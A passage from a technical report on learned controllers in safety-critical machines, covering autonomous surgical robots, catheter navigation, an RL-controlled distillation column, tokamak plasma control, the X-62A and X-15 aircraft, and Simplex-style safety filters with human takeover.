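Uncorrected delays in the training data can also make a policy perform worse. On the first version of the device that recorded the surgeon's movements, the depth reading arrived about a third of a second later than the tilt reading. When Yee and colleagues trained a policy without correcting for this delay, it lifted the tissue in 19% of simulated runs, compared with 81% for the corrected policy. Yet the uncorrected policy had slightly lower error on held-out recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between held-out error and task performance in simulation.

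### Levels of surgical autonomy

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for the autonomy of medical robots that researchers still use:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon stays in continuous control, and the robot steadies or restricts the movement |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon chooses a task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out |
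| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes ways to do a task, the surgeon approves one, and the robot carries it out |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation by itself |

Surgeons still control clinical operations. According to Yee and colleagues, surgeons at a console used robots of the da Vinci family, the most common type, in about 3.15 million procedures in 2025. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes learned policies as not yet in clinical deployment. Some robots in hospitals work at level 2, for example when they mill bone to a plan the surgeon approved before the operation. Milling bone needs no learned policy, because bone is rigid and stays where the scan showed it.

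The rabbit policy also belongs at about level 2. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to mark each phase of the operation, and could take back control at any moment.

### Why stopping may not be safe

A train can normally stop safely, but "stop" is ambiguous for a surgical robot. It could mean holding the instruments still, opening their jaws, withdrawing them from the patient or switching off the motors, and each is dangerous at some point in an operation.

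The safe action for a surgical robot depends on what its instruments are doing. If one is clamping a bleeding artery, the robot should hold still, because opening the jaws would restart the bleeding. If one is pulling tissue tight, holding still can tear the tissue, because organs in the upper abdomen may move by a centimetre or more as the patient breathes. If the electrosurgery is on, the current must stop at once, but the instrument may need to keep its grip.

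Doing nothing also harms the patient when a vessel is open. If it bleeds at 100 millilitres a minute and a surgeon needs three minutes to take over and close it, the patient loses 300 millilitres, about 6% of an adult's blood.

The right response therefore depends on the phase of the operation, which a policy may fail to identify. Yee and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise the phase from the endoscope video. With the endoscope they used in the live operations, the network's output matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6% of the policy's control steps, so a stopping rule based on it would have used the wrong phase about three times out of four.

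In one of the four operations, a joint-limit governor, which halts an arm that approaches the end of its range, stopped the left arm before the policy acted because the arm had started from an awkward joint position. The surgeon finished the operation by hand and the rabbit recovered. The stop was harmless because the policy had not yet acted on any tissue. In the first rabbit, a stop 25 seconds into the run would have come in the middle of the cut.

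### Reinforcement learning for retraction and catheters

RL in surgery has mostly been limited to simulators and plastic models. An early example is tissue retraction, in which an instrument lifts tissue aside so that the surgeon can see beneath it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to lift the fat off a simulated kidney and expose a tumour. The policy moved the instrument in steps of half a millimetre. The reward rose as the instrument approached its target and fell by one point whenever the arm left a safe zone or touched an organ.

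The researchers then calculated the violation rate, which is the share of the policy's input range that leads to a forbidden move. They passed ranges of positions through the network, rather than single positions, to get bounds on the output. Where the bounds were too wide to show whether a range led to a forbidden move, they split the range and repeated the calculation. The violation rate averaged 3.07% for the policy with the safety penalty and 27% for one without it, and both policies exposed the tumour about equally well.

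The average violation rate of 3.07% covers eleven limits, nine of which the policy fully respected. One of the other two had a violation rate of 9.4%. The last, on the side facing the spine, had a rate of 24.4%, which would matter far more to a surgeon than the average.

Pore and colleagues treat the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That is correct only if the instrument is no more likely to be in the dangerous part of the range than in any other part of equal size. In 1,000 simulated runs, the instrument rarely entered the dangerous part, but it could do so more often in different anatomy.

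More recent RL work concerns catheters, thin tubes that doctors push through blood vessels. About 64% of studies on autonomous catheter navigation use RL, according to *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025). A major application is thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from an artery in the brain after a stroke. A doctor inserts a guidewire and a catheter at the groin, steers them up to the neck, then sends finer instruments into the brain to pull out the clot.

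Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy*, split the route from groin to neck into sections and trained one RL policy for each. A fixed rule determined which policy was in control. A single policy trained for the whole route completed shorter parts in 78% and 98% of simulated runs on the right side of the body, but never completed the full route. The specialised policies, trained and tested on the same vessels, together completed it every time.

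On a transparent plastic model of the vessels, the specialised policies reached the right common carotid artery in the neck in every trial and the next artery, the right internal carotid, in 80% of trials. They failed on the left side, where the angle is too sharp even for an expert using the same straight catheter.

A second study by this group tested how well such policies cope with vessels they have not seen. Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, compared a standard RL policy with one that also learns a model of how the catheter responds and uses it to plan ahead. Both trained on the vessels of ten patients:

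| Test | Runs per policy | With a learned model | Standard RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vessels of five new patients | 250 | 58% | 36% |
| Plastic model of vessels from the training set | 25 | 68% | 60% |

The difference on the plastic model could easily be chance. Success rates were higher on the model than in simulation, but this does not show that the policies work better on real equipment, because the vessels were familiar and the runs had a longer time limit.

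Under the planning policy, the instrument's tip pressed on the simulated vessel wall with an average force of 0.15 newtons, well below the 1.5 newtons that the researchers use as a threshold for rupture. But the reward includes only progress, time and arrival, so it doesn't penalize force, and the planning policy pressed harder than the standard one. The simulator also treated the vessel walls as rigid. The highest force in the worst runs would be a better measure of safety, because a brief peak can puncture a vessel even if the average is low.

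At least one group has tested RL policies on a living animal. Yee and colleagues describe work by Long and colleagues in which policies trained in simulation retracted tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips. None of these assisting tasks used electrosurgery.

### Imitation learning on pads, organs and live animals

Imitation learning has taken on longer procedures, with mixed results. Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SutureBot*, recorded 1,890 demonstrations of stitching on a rubber-like practice pad and trained four kinds of policy on them. About a quarter of the demonstrations began from a failed attempt and showed how to recover, an idea borrowed from DAGGER. Each policy then attempted ten complete stitches on a research version of the da Vinci robot. These are the best policy's successes out of ten:

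| Conditions | Pick up needle | Push needle through | Pull thread through | Tie knot | Whole stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| New wound shapes | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Darker light from the side | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Instruments switched | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying the four success rates in the first row gives 26%, close to the result of 3 out of 10. To complete 99 stitches out of 100, a policy would need to succeed at each of the four steps about 99.75% of the time. The researchers also reset the robot by hand after each failed step, so every step began from a reasonable position. In an operation, a badly held needle would make the next step harder.

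A related system, SRT-H, did much better on a different procedure. One imitation policy chooses the next step and expresses it in words, and a second turns those words and the camera images into movement. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that SRT-H clipped and cut the duct and artery on all eight pig gallbladders tested, without human help. The organs were outside the body (ex vivo), so they did not bleed or move with breathing. With eight successes in eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Haworth and colleagues note that clipping and cutting require less dexterity than stitching.

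A policy can also play a smaller part in an operation. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to do the assistant's job of catching the loose thread after each stitch and holding it tight. Four types of policy caught the thread in 50% to 75% of trials on a silicone pad. Most failures were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. The cameras gave the policies poor information about distance, and more demonstrations did not fix this. Near real tissue, a gripper that overshoots would press on whatever is behind the thread.

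The success rate of two policies fell to 10% when the researchers kept the task the same but removed the blue cloth around the pad, exposing the room behind it.

In a trial with a surgeon, the best policy handled 23 of 25 stitches. Wang and colleagues note that the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one would for a human assistant. The trial therefore measured the surgeon and the robot together, which is a fair way to test an assistant but does not reliably show how well the policy would perform without the surgeon's help.

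The rabbit experiment came closest to a real operation. Yee and colleagues attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits. They had earlier compared 31 policy designs in a simulator. As they let more of the image network adapt to the surgical data, the error on held-out recordings fell steadily, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its trocar rose from 6% to 69%. They therefore chose the design based on its performance in simulated operations rather than its error on the recordings.

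The policy then operated on four other rabbits. It completed the appendectomy in three of them, and the governor stopped the fourth attempt before the policy acted:

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s |
| Time with electrosurgery on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Largest deviation at the trocar | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm |

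A deviation of more than 5 millimetres would trigger an automatic abort. The cutting jaw was closed whenever the current was on. All four animals were alive a week later with no visible abnormality. These are impressive results for a learned policy, but they come from 66 seconds of control in three animals, on a single day, with a surgeon marking the phases. A policy that failed in half of all operations would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

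### Failure detectors and attacks

If a policy cannot be made reliable enough, a separate detector might warn the surgeon in time. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs no examples of failure. A network learns from successful demonstrations to predict what the camera should show shortly after a given series of commands. During an operation, the detector scores how far the actual image differs from that prediction.

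The alarm threshold is the highest score in 19 further successful runs. If a new successful run is of the same kind as those 19, it has at most a one-in-twenty chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the false alarm rate should be at most 5%. The rate can rise if the patient, the lighting or the camera differs from those in the earlier runs.

The detector was tested on imitation policies for four tasks, two in simulation and two on a research robot with synthetic tissue. With a camera near the instrument tip, it caught 95.6% of 320 failures and gave false alarms in 2.5% of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera farther away, it caught only 46.2% of failures. A hospital with only an endoscope could see results closer to the lower figure, depending on how near the endoscope is to the tissue.

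The researchers caused most of the failures on purpose, for example by making the gripper open. Of the 90 failures that the policies produced on their own, the detector with the close camera missed 11. These 90 matter more because failures in an operating theatre will not be deliberate.

Detection also took 0.98 seconds on average, and 3.4 seconds when the needle started from an unfamiliar position. The rabbit policy kept the electrosurgery on for only three to five seconds, so much of the cut could be complete before an alarm that came after one second. Huang and colleagues do not settle what the robot should do after an alarm, so the problem of stopping safely remains.

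Deliberate interference is another risk. In 620 trials on plastic and foam models, Jin and colleagues found that subtly manipulating the camera images reduced the success of imitation policies by 61% on average.

### The case for autonomy

Better access to treatment is the strongest reason to accept some of these risks. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to an autonomous surgery programme. Two of the teams plan to use learned control for thrombectomy. Siemens Healthineers combines RL with physics-based navigation, and Philips uses imitation learning.

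According to ARPA-H's description of its *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* (AIR) programme, only 12% of the 335,000 Americans who could benefit from a thrombectomy each year receive one, leaving about 295,000 without the procedure. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform it, and ARPA-H estimates that every ten minutes of delay adds 39 days of disability. If the effect is proportional, saving an hour would spare a patient about 234 days of disability.

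For many of these patients, the alternative to a robot is late treatment or none, so a robot could help them even if it were somewhat worse than a specialist. How much worse it could be and still help depends on how often it injures people who would have recovered reasonably well without treatment, and there is no evidence on this yet.

The access argument supports surgical robots in general more clearly than it supports autonomy, because a specialist in a large hospital could steer a robot in a small hospital over a network. In their study of specialised policies, Robertshaw and colleagues see autonomy for now as a complement to remote control, for example as a backup if the connection drops. Autonomy would help most where there are too few specialists even for remote work.

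But the hospitals with the most to gain are also the least likely to have someone who can take over from the robot. If a catheter punctures an artery in the brain, a local doctor who has never performed a thrombectomy may be unable to help. A robot for such a hospital would need to be more dependable than one that a specialist supervises.

AIR's milestones are ambitious compared with present results. The teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a laboratory or biological model after 24 months, and complete autonomous operations in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. The RL policies described above steer a catheter only as far as the neck and do not remove a clot. Neither milestone requires a test on a patient, so clinical trials would still be needed after both were met.

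### Adverse events and the most serious failures

Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 10,624 reports of problems in robotic surgery in the US Food and Drug Administration's database for 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths and 1,391 of injuries. Many described equipment faults, such as electric arcs from an instrument or parts that broke off inside the patient. The robots of that period copied a surgeon's movements, so these reports are not evidence about learned controllers. The same should be true of newer reports as long as learned controllers remain out of clinical use.

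The following ranking is therefore a judgement, made on the same principle as the one for trains. It assumes that a policy carries out a task while a surgeon watches.

| Rank | Failure | Possible consequence | Time to harm | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong plane or structure | A cut through the bile duct, a nerve or a major vessel | Immediate, though symptoms may take days | The surgeon confirms the target before each cut; no-go zones, if the anatomy is known |
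| 2 | Misfired energy device | A burn through bowel or a vessel | About a second; a leak may appear days later | Interlocks on the jaw and the power supply |
| 3 | Excess force | Torn tissue or a punctured vessel | Under a second once the tissue reaches its limit | Force limits, if the robot can measure force |
| 4 | Failure to notice bleeding | Blood loss and an obscured camera view | Seconds for a large vessel, otherwise minutes | The supervising surgeon |
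| 5 | Poor handover | Lost grip, torn tissue or delayed control of bleeding | Seconds to minutes | Position checks before the handover, and practice |
| 6 | Error carried into the next step | A loose clip or stitch that later leaks | Minutes to days | A check after each step |

Cutting the wrong structure ranks first because it can happen while every part of the robot works correctly. In gallbladder removal, a surgeon can mistake the main bile duct for the smaller duct that leads to the gallbladder. An imitation policy could make the same mistake in a patient with unusual anatomy. The instrument would go where the policy directed it, with normal force and a closed jaw, and a supervising surgeon might misread the anatomy too because both rely on the same image.

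Energy devices are easier to guard. Current flowed only if the rabbit policy requested it twice in a row, the jaw was closed, the system was armed and the operator had given permission. On recordings that the policy had not seen, it wrongly requested current at a rate of 0.019, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 0.05. That limit may be reasonable with the four other checks, but would be alarming without them. The checks also do not detect whether the closed jaw is holding the appendix or the bowel.

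Current experiments test bleeding less than any other failure. Silicone pads and ex vivo organs do not bleed. Huang and colleagues covered the camera image with artificial blood drops, and their detector caught every case, but this shows only that it can detect a dirty lens, not that it can detect bleeding from an open vessel. The safety measurements from the rabbits cover the trocars, the jaw and the current, but not bleeding.

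A mistake about the phase can carry over into the rest of the procedure. The network that Yee and colleagues trained to recognise the phase could not return to an earlier one. On a rabbit cadaver, it jumped to the final phase after about ten seconds, so the surgeon marked the phases in the live operations. Handover carries a similar risk. In two of the three successful operations, two of the six starting measurements were outside the range in the demonstrations, so the policy began from a position that its training covered poorly.

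A missed bleed ranks fourth only because a surgeon can normally see it and take over. In a hospital with no surgeon able to do this, it would rank first or second.

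## Chemical plants, fusion reactors and aircraft

There is no confirmed case of a learned policy driving passenger trains or operating on patients in routine care, but RL has controlled other hazardous or expensive machines. An RL policy has controlled a distillation column in Japan for more than four years. Two experimental fusion reactors and a fighter aircraft have used learned controllers for much shorter periods.

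### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points, using waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, supplemented by steam. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which was sponsored by the control-system supplier Yokogawa, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes before the plant adopted reinforcement learning. They did this to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Rain or a sudden change in temperature could upset the column, and conventional automation had not solved the problem.

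The RL policy took over both valves and set their openings itself, which makes it a direct controller beneath a protective layer. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the training algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. The policy trained on a simulator of the plant. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), written by a Yokogawa vice president, reports about 30 training trials, though one trial on a slow column may contain many decisions.

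According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers next compared the policy's commands with past operating data, then with live data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with the commands. Past data could not show what the policy's own commands would have caused. Then, for six months, the policy only gave advice, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. This showed the effects of the advice they accepted, but not of the advice they rejected.

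The policy took direct control on 17 January 2022 and kept it for 35 days, until the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. The companies had set 30 days as the criterion for success. According to Control Global, nobody had to take over and all the column's product met specification. Fixed rules limited the policy's commands. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. Operators could also switch the policy off and return to normal control.

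Nothing in the public record suggests that the policy made a dangerous mistake, but the operators were not always comfortable with it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators cannot easily tell a good but unfamiliar command from a faulty one. The staff say operators now feel comfortable with the policy, which is good for the plant's output but may make them slower to question a faulty command.

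ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after it had coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C over the year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. This figure excludes steam used elsewhere in the plant.

It is less clear whether the policy stayed the same. The 2023 announcement says that the same control model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. The later case study says that a new, more stable version began operating after the shutdown, in April 2022. Both statements could be true if the old model would have worked but the companies chose to replace it. The 35-day trial and the following year would then be evidence about two different policies.

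Four years of continuous running is about 35,000 hours. If the policy made no dangerous error in that time, its true rate of such errors is below about one in 12,000 hours, with 95% confidence. Even SIL 1 requires a rate below one in 100,000 hours, and showing that from operating experience alone would take 34 years without a dangerous error. ENEOS does not need to show this as long as the interlocks work, and the company's manager told the conference that the model "was never the only safety barrier".

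Yokogawa built the system, and JSR, which owned the plant at the time, evaluated its safety. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) subsidised the trial. The JSR manager responsible for production technology and Yokogawa's project head had both served on the committee that wrote METI's guidelines for evaluating AI in plant safety. They were well qualified to judge the controller, but neither was independent of it, and the companies' accounts mention no outside assessor.

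Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a later, larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP policies jointly control acid gas removal. This process uses chemicals called amines to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide can kill within minutes at high concentrations, so the process is more obviously hazardous than controlling a liquid level. The companies introduced the policies in three phases and report that the process now uses 10% to 15% less amine and steam, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that engineers tested the policies on simulated disturbances before the rollout and left the plant's interlocks intact.

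Yokogawa has since made the technology easier to buy. *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of the company's plant control system that supports "AI control", on sale from 19 November 2026. A customer can install a standard function much faster than it could complete a custom project, and may be tempted to skip the six months of human review that ENEOS went through.

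### Plasma in two tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls. The plasma moves and changes shape within thousandths of a second, too fast for a person to control by hand.

In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that an RL policy had controlled the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy read 92 measurements, mostly of magnetic fields and coil currents, and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller created the plasma and then handed over to the policy, which produced several plasma shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

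The researchers trained the policy entirely in a simulator and froze it before the experiments. During training, they used domain randomisation and discouraged the policy from entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. This second measure is useful for any machine whose model is only partly reliable, but it requires engineers to know where the model fails.

The first policies left persistent errors, such as a plasma current that stayed slightly off target, which Brendan Tracey and colleagues later worked on. A PID controller removes such an error through its accumulated-error term, which a policy lacks unless the designer supplies something similar. In simulation, the improved policies controlled the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurately and learned new tasks at least three times as fast. Experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

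At the second tokamak, DIII-D in San Diego, an RL policy worked at a higher level, setting targets that conventional controllers carried out. Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the policy had adjusted the heating power and plasma shape to avoid tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect, heat leaks out, and the plasma can collapse.

Seo and colleagues first trained a neural network on past experiments to predict the plasma's pressure and a score $T$ for how likely it was to tear. This network then served as the simulator. The reward was

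$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is the normalised pressure and $k$ is a threshold the researchers choose. Higher pressure means more fusion, so below the threshold the policy has every reason to push the pressure up. The reward does not distinguish a plasma far below the threshold from one just under it, much like the driving reward that peaked exactly at the speed limit. In the experiment the policy kept the predicted risk below the threshold and avoided the instability under conditions where it otherwise tends to occur. But the policy learned from the same network that estimated the risk, so an error in that network would affect both.

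More recent work at TCV has used RL outside the control loop. In 2025, Allen Wang and colleagues reported using it to plan how to shut a plasma down without triggering an instability. Engineers can inspect such a plan before the experiment starts, but they cannot check the 10,000 decisions a second that a controller makes during it.

The laboratories that ran these machines decided for themselves whether to try the policies. They mainly risked equipment and research time, because nobody stands beside a tokamak during a pulse and the pulse ends within seconds. A plasma collapse is more serious in a larger machine, where the plasma carries far more energy and can damage the vessel. DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a more powerful tokamak that the company is building, so failed experiments may become less acceptable.

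### A fighter aircraft with safety pilots

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight controls. In December 2022, AI agents flew it for more than 17 hours in total. In September 2023, an agent flew it in a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of around 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, did not say who won.

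Machine-learning agents trained in simulators chose the manoeuvres, but DARPA and the Air Force have published few details of the agents' inputs, rewards or commands. It is therefore hard to say how much of the flying was done by RL and how much by the aircraft's conventional control system.

Safety pilots were aboard every flight and could take over, but the Air Force says they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft can also disconnect an experimental controller and return control to a pilot if the flight exceeds set limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (Sherifi, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for future aircraft, with a monitor that switches from the learned controller to a conventional backup.

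The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Such rapid changes help a research programme because engineers can quickly correct differences between the simulator and the aircraft, but they also mean that the flights did not all test the same controller. The Air Force approved these flights as experiments, which is very different from certifying an aircraft for passengers. The X-62A remains a research aircraft, and the Air Force has planned a new radar for it so that later tests can include opponents beyond visual range.

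### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when his X-15, an experimental rocket plane, broke up in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The controller, the MH-96, adjusted its own gains during the flight, which determined how strongly it responded to errors, but it did not learn by RL.

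Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain how the adjustment worked. The MH-96 filtered its own output to pick out oscillations of about half a cycle per second, where it was likely to become unstable. It then computed

$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

where $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is the filter and $k_{set}$ is the largest acceptable oscillation. If $y$ was positive, the gain went down, and otherwise it went up. The gain therefore stayed as high as possible without visible instability. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two other X-15s, which had no such adjustment.

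The drawback was that the controller always worked close to instability. A high gain is harmless in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect. As the aircraft descends, the same surface movement produces a larger force, so the gain has to fall quickly enough to compensate.

NASA's later review of the accident gives a detailed sequence of events. These are the main steps in Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, with times counted from the release of the X-15 from its carrier aircraft:

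| Time (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | A motor in a scientific experiment begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments |
| 1:33–1:53 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, exceeds the planned angles, and the nose starts to drift to the right |
| 2:21 | He reports that the automatic damping of pitch and roll has disconnected |
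| 2:58 | He switches to direct control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The MH-96 thus began its violent oscillation only after the spin ended. A control surface already moving at full speed lags behind its commands, and this lag can sustain an oscillation. The air was also getting denser quickly. According to Dydek and colleagues, the aircraft left the spin at 118,000 feet and broke up at about 65,000 feet, where the air is roughly 12 times as dense.

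Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they do not treat the MH-96 as the main cause of the accident. The electrical fault started it, and management had not required environmental testing of the experiment that produced the fault. Neither the aircraft's design nor ground control then alerted Adams that his data and controls might be unreliable. Ground control kept telling him he was in good shape, even 36 seconds before he reported the spin. His main attitude display also had two modes, and the evidence suggests he reacted to one as if it were the other.

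The MH-96 contributed in two ways. It tended to oscillate at or near maximum gain, as engineers knew, and its design allowed a controller fault to interfere with the pilot's own control. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to direct control, but the evidence indicates he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation.

Dydek and colleagues attribute more of the accident to the controller. They simulated an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and obtained a similar drift, spin and oscillation. A modern adaptive controller handled the same fault in their simulation, and they argue that it would have flown every X-15 mission safely. This claim goes too far, because the size of the fault is an assumption and the simulated pilot was a PID controller that could not misread a display. The simulation also did not reproduce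 the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. It shows that the MH-96 could not handle one plausible fault, but not that this fault caused the accident.

Engineers did not abandon adaptive control. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says that a design for its Space Launch System rocket is based partly on the MH-96. The design uses an adaptive part to supplement a conventional controller whose gains engineers set in advance.

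A frozen policy cannot raise its own gain, so it would not fail in exactly this way. The accident is more relevant to policies that adjust themselves in service, such as the metro controller Meta-ATO. The MH-96 followed a single one-line rule, and its designers knew its main weakness. The equivalent weakness would be much harder to find in a neural network that keeps learning.

### Protective layers compared

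The machines differ most in what happens after someone or something overrules the controller:

| Machine | What could overrule the controller | What happened next, or would have | Who was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS column | Command limits, interlocks and operators | Normal control or a shutdown | Plant staff and neighbours |
| TCV and DIII-D | The tokamak's own control and protection systems | The pulse ended | Nobody beside the machine |
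| X-62A | Automatic disconnection and safety pilots | A pilot flew the aircraft | Both crews |
| X-15 | The pilot, by disengaging the MH-96 | A pilot flew a damaged and confusing aircraft | The pilot |

The ENEOS column is the best precedent for a train. In both cases, a policy can pursue efficiency while separate equipment prevents most accidents, and the machine can usually stop. The six months of advice would also work well on a railway, which could show drivers a policy's recommendations through an autumn and a winter, and record when they disagreed with it, before letting it control the brakes.

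But a column changes slowly. Operators used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, and a worried operator had time to phone a colleague. In that time a train at 350 km/h covers almost 88 km, so its automatic layer has to work without human help. On very slippery rails even ATP may not stop the train in time, and the ENEOS record is no evidence that this failure is unlikely.

Surgery is further from these examples. On TCV, a policy trained only in a simulator controlled a fast and unstable process, but physicists can model magnetic coils far more accurately than anyone can model a particular patient's tissue. Researchers could also lose a plasma and try again. The X-62A is a closer match, because its safety depended on an expert who watched and could take over at once. But a pilot who takes over at altitude usually has an intact aircraft and some time, whereas a surgeon may take over after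 the robot has made the cut. The lesson from the X-15 for the operating theatre is that taking control should also disconnect the policy, so that nobody has to remember a second step during an emergency.

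## Safety filters, fallback controllers and human takeover

Useful properties of a large neural network are very hard to prove, so many engineers propose assuring a small safety filter instead of the learned policy. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks any that could lead to harm. If the filter is sound, engineers can treat the policy as a black box and retrain it without repeating the safety proof. Automatic train protection (ATP) already works this way on railways. Most other machines have no equivalent, and for some it is unclear what a filter should do after it blocks an action.

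### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It pairs the complex controller, here a learned policy, with a simple fallback controller that engineers can verify. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by the next cycle.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the machine safe from that state, a switch passes the action on.
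4. If not, the switch hands control to the fallback controller.

The recovery region is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe. It is never larger than the recoverable set, which is defined for the best possible controller, and is often much smaller. A cautious fallback controller therefore makes the monitor intervene early. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2021) describes later versions that enlarge the region, or that tolerate a limited modelling error or network delay.

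A train makes a simple example. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, consider one at position $x$ with speed $v$ that must not pass position $e$. Every $T$ seconds the controller either accelerates at rate $A$ or brakes at rate $B$. The monitor allows acceleration only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

The first three terms give the train's position after one more cycle of acceleration, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 50 m/s (180 km/h), with $T$ equal to one second and acceleration and braking rates of 0.5 m/s², the train needs 2,500 metres to stop if it brakes at once. It may accelerate for another cycle only if at least 2,600.5 metres remain, so the monitor has to intervene about 100 metres before the last point at which braking could still stop the train in time.

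Engineers can prove, with software that checks each step of the proof, that a train under this rule never passes $e$, however many cycles it runs, and the proof does not refer to the policy.

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar arrangement, called run-time assurance. It first appeared in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The standard adds an input manager, which checks the data the monitor relies on, and allows several recovery functions for different situations. A regulator would have to decide during certification whether to accept such a monitor in place of evidence about the policy.

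If disturbances are random, even the best fallback controller may fail. In Zhong and colleagues' method, the designer therefore sets a tolerable probability of reaching an unsafe state, and a supervisor rejects any action that would raise the estimated risk above it. The guarantee covers only a limited time. If the fallback controller has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing at each decision and the designer tolerates a total risk of 1%, the guarantee lasts about 1,000 decisions, or 100 seconds at 10 decisions a second.

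### Shielding

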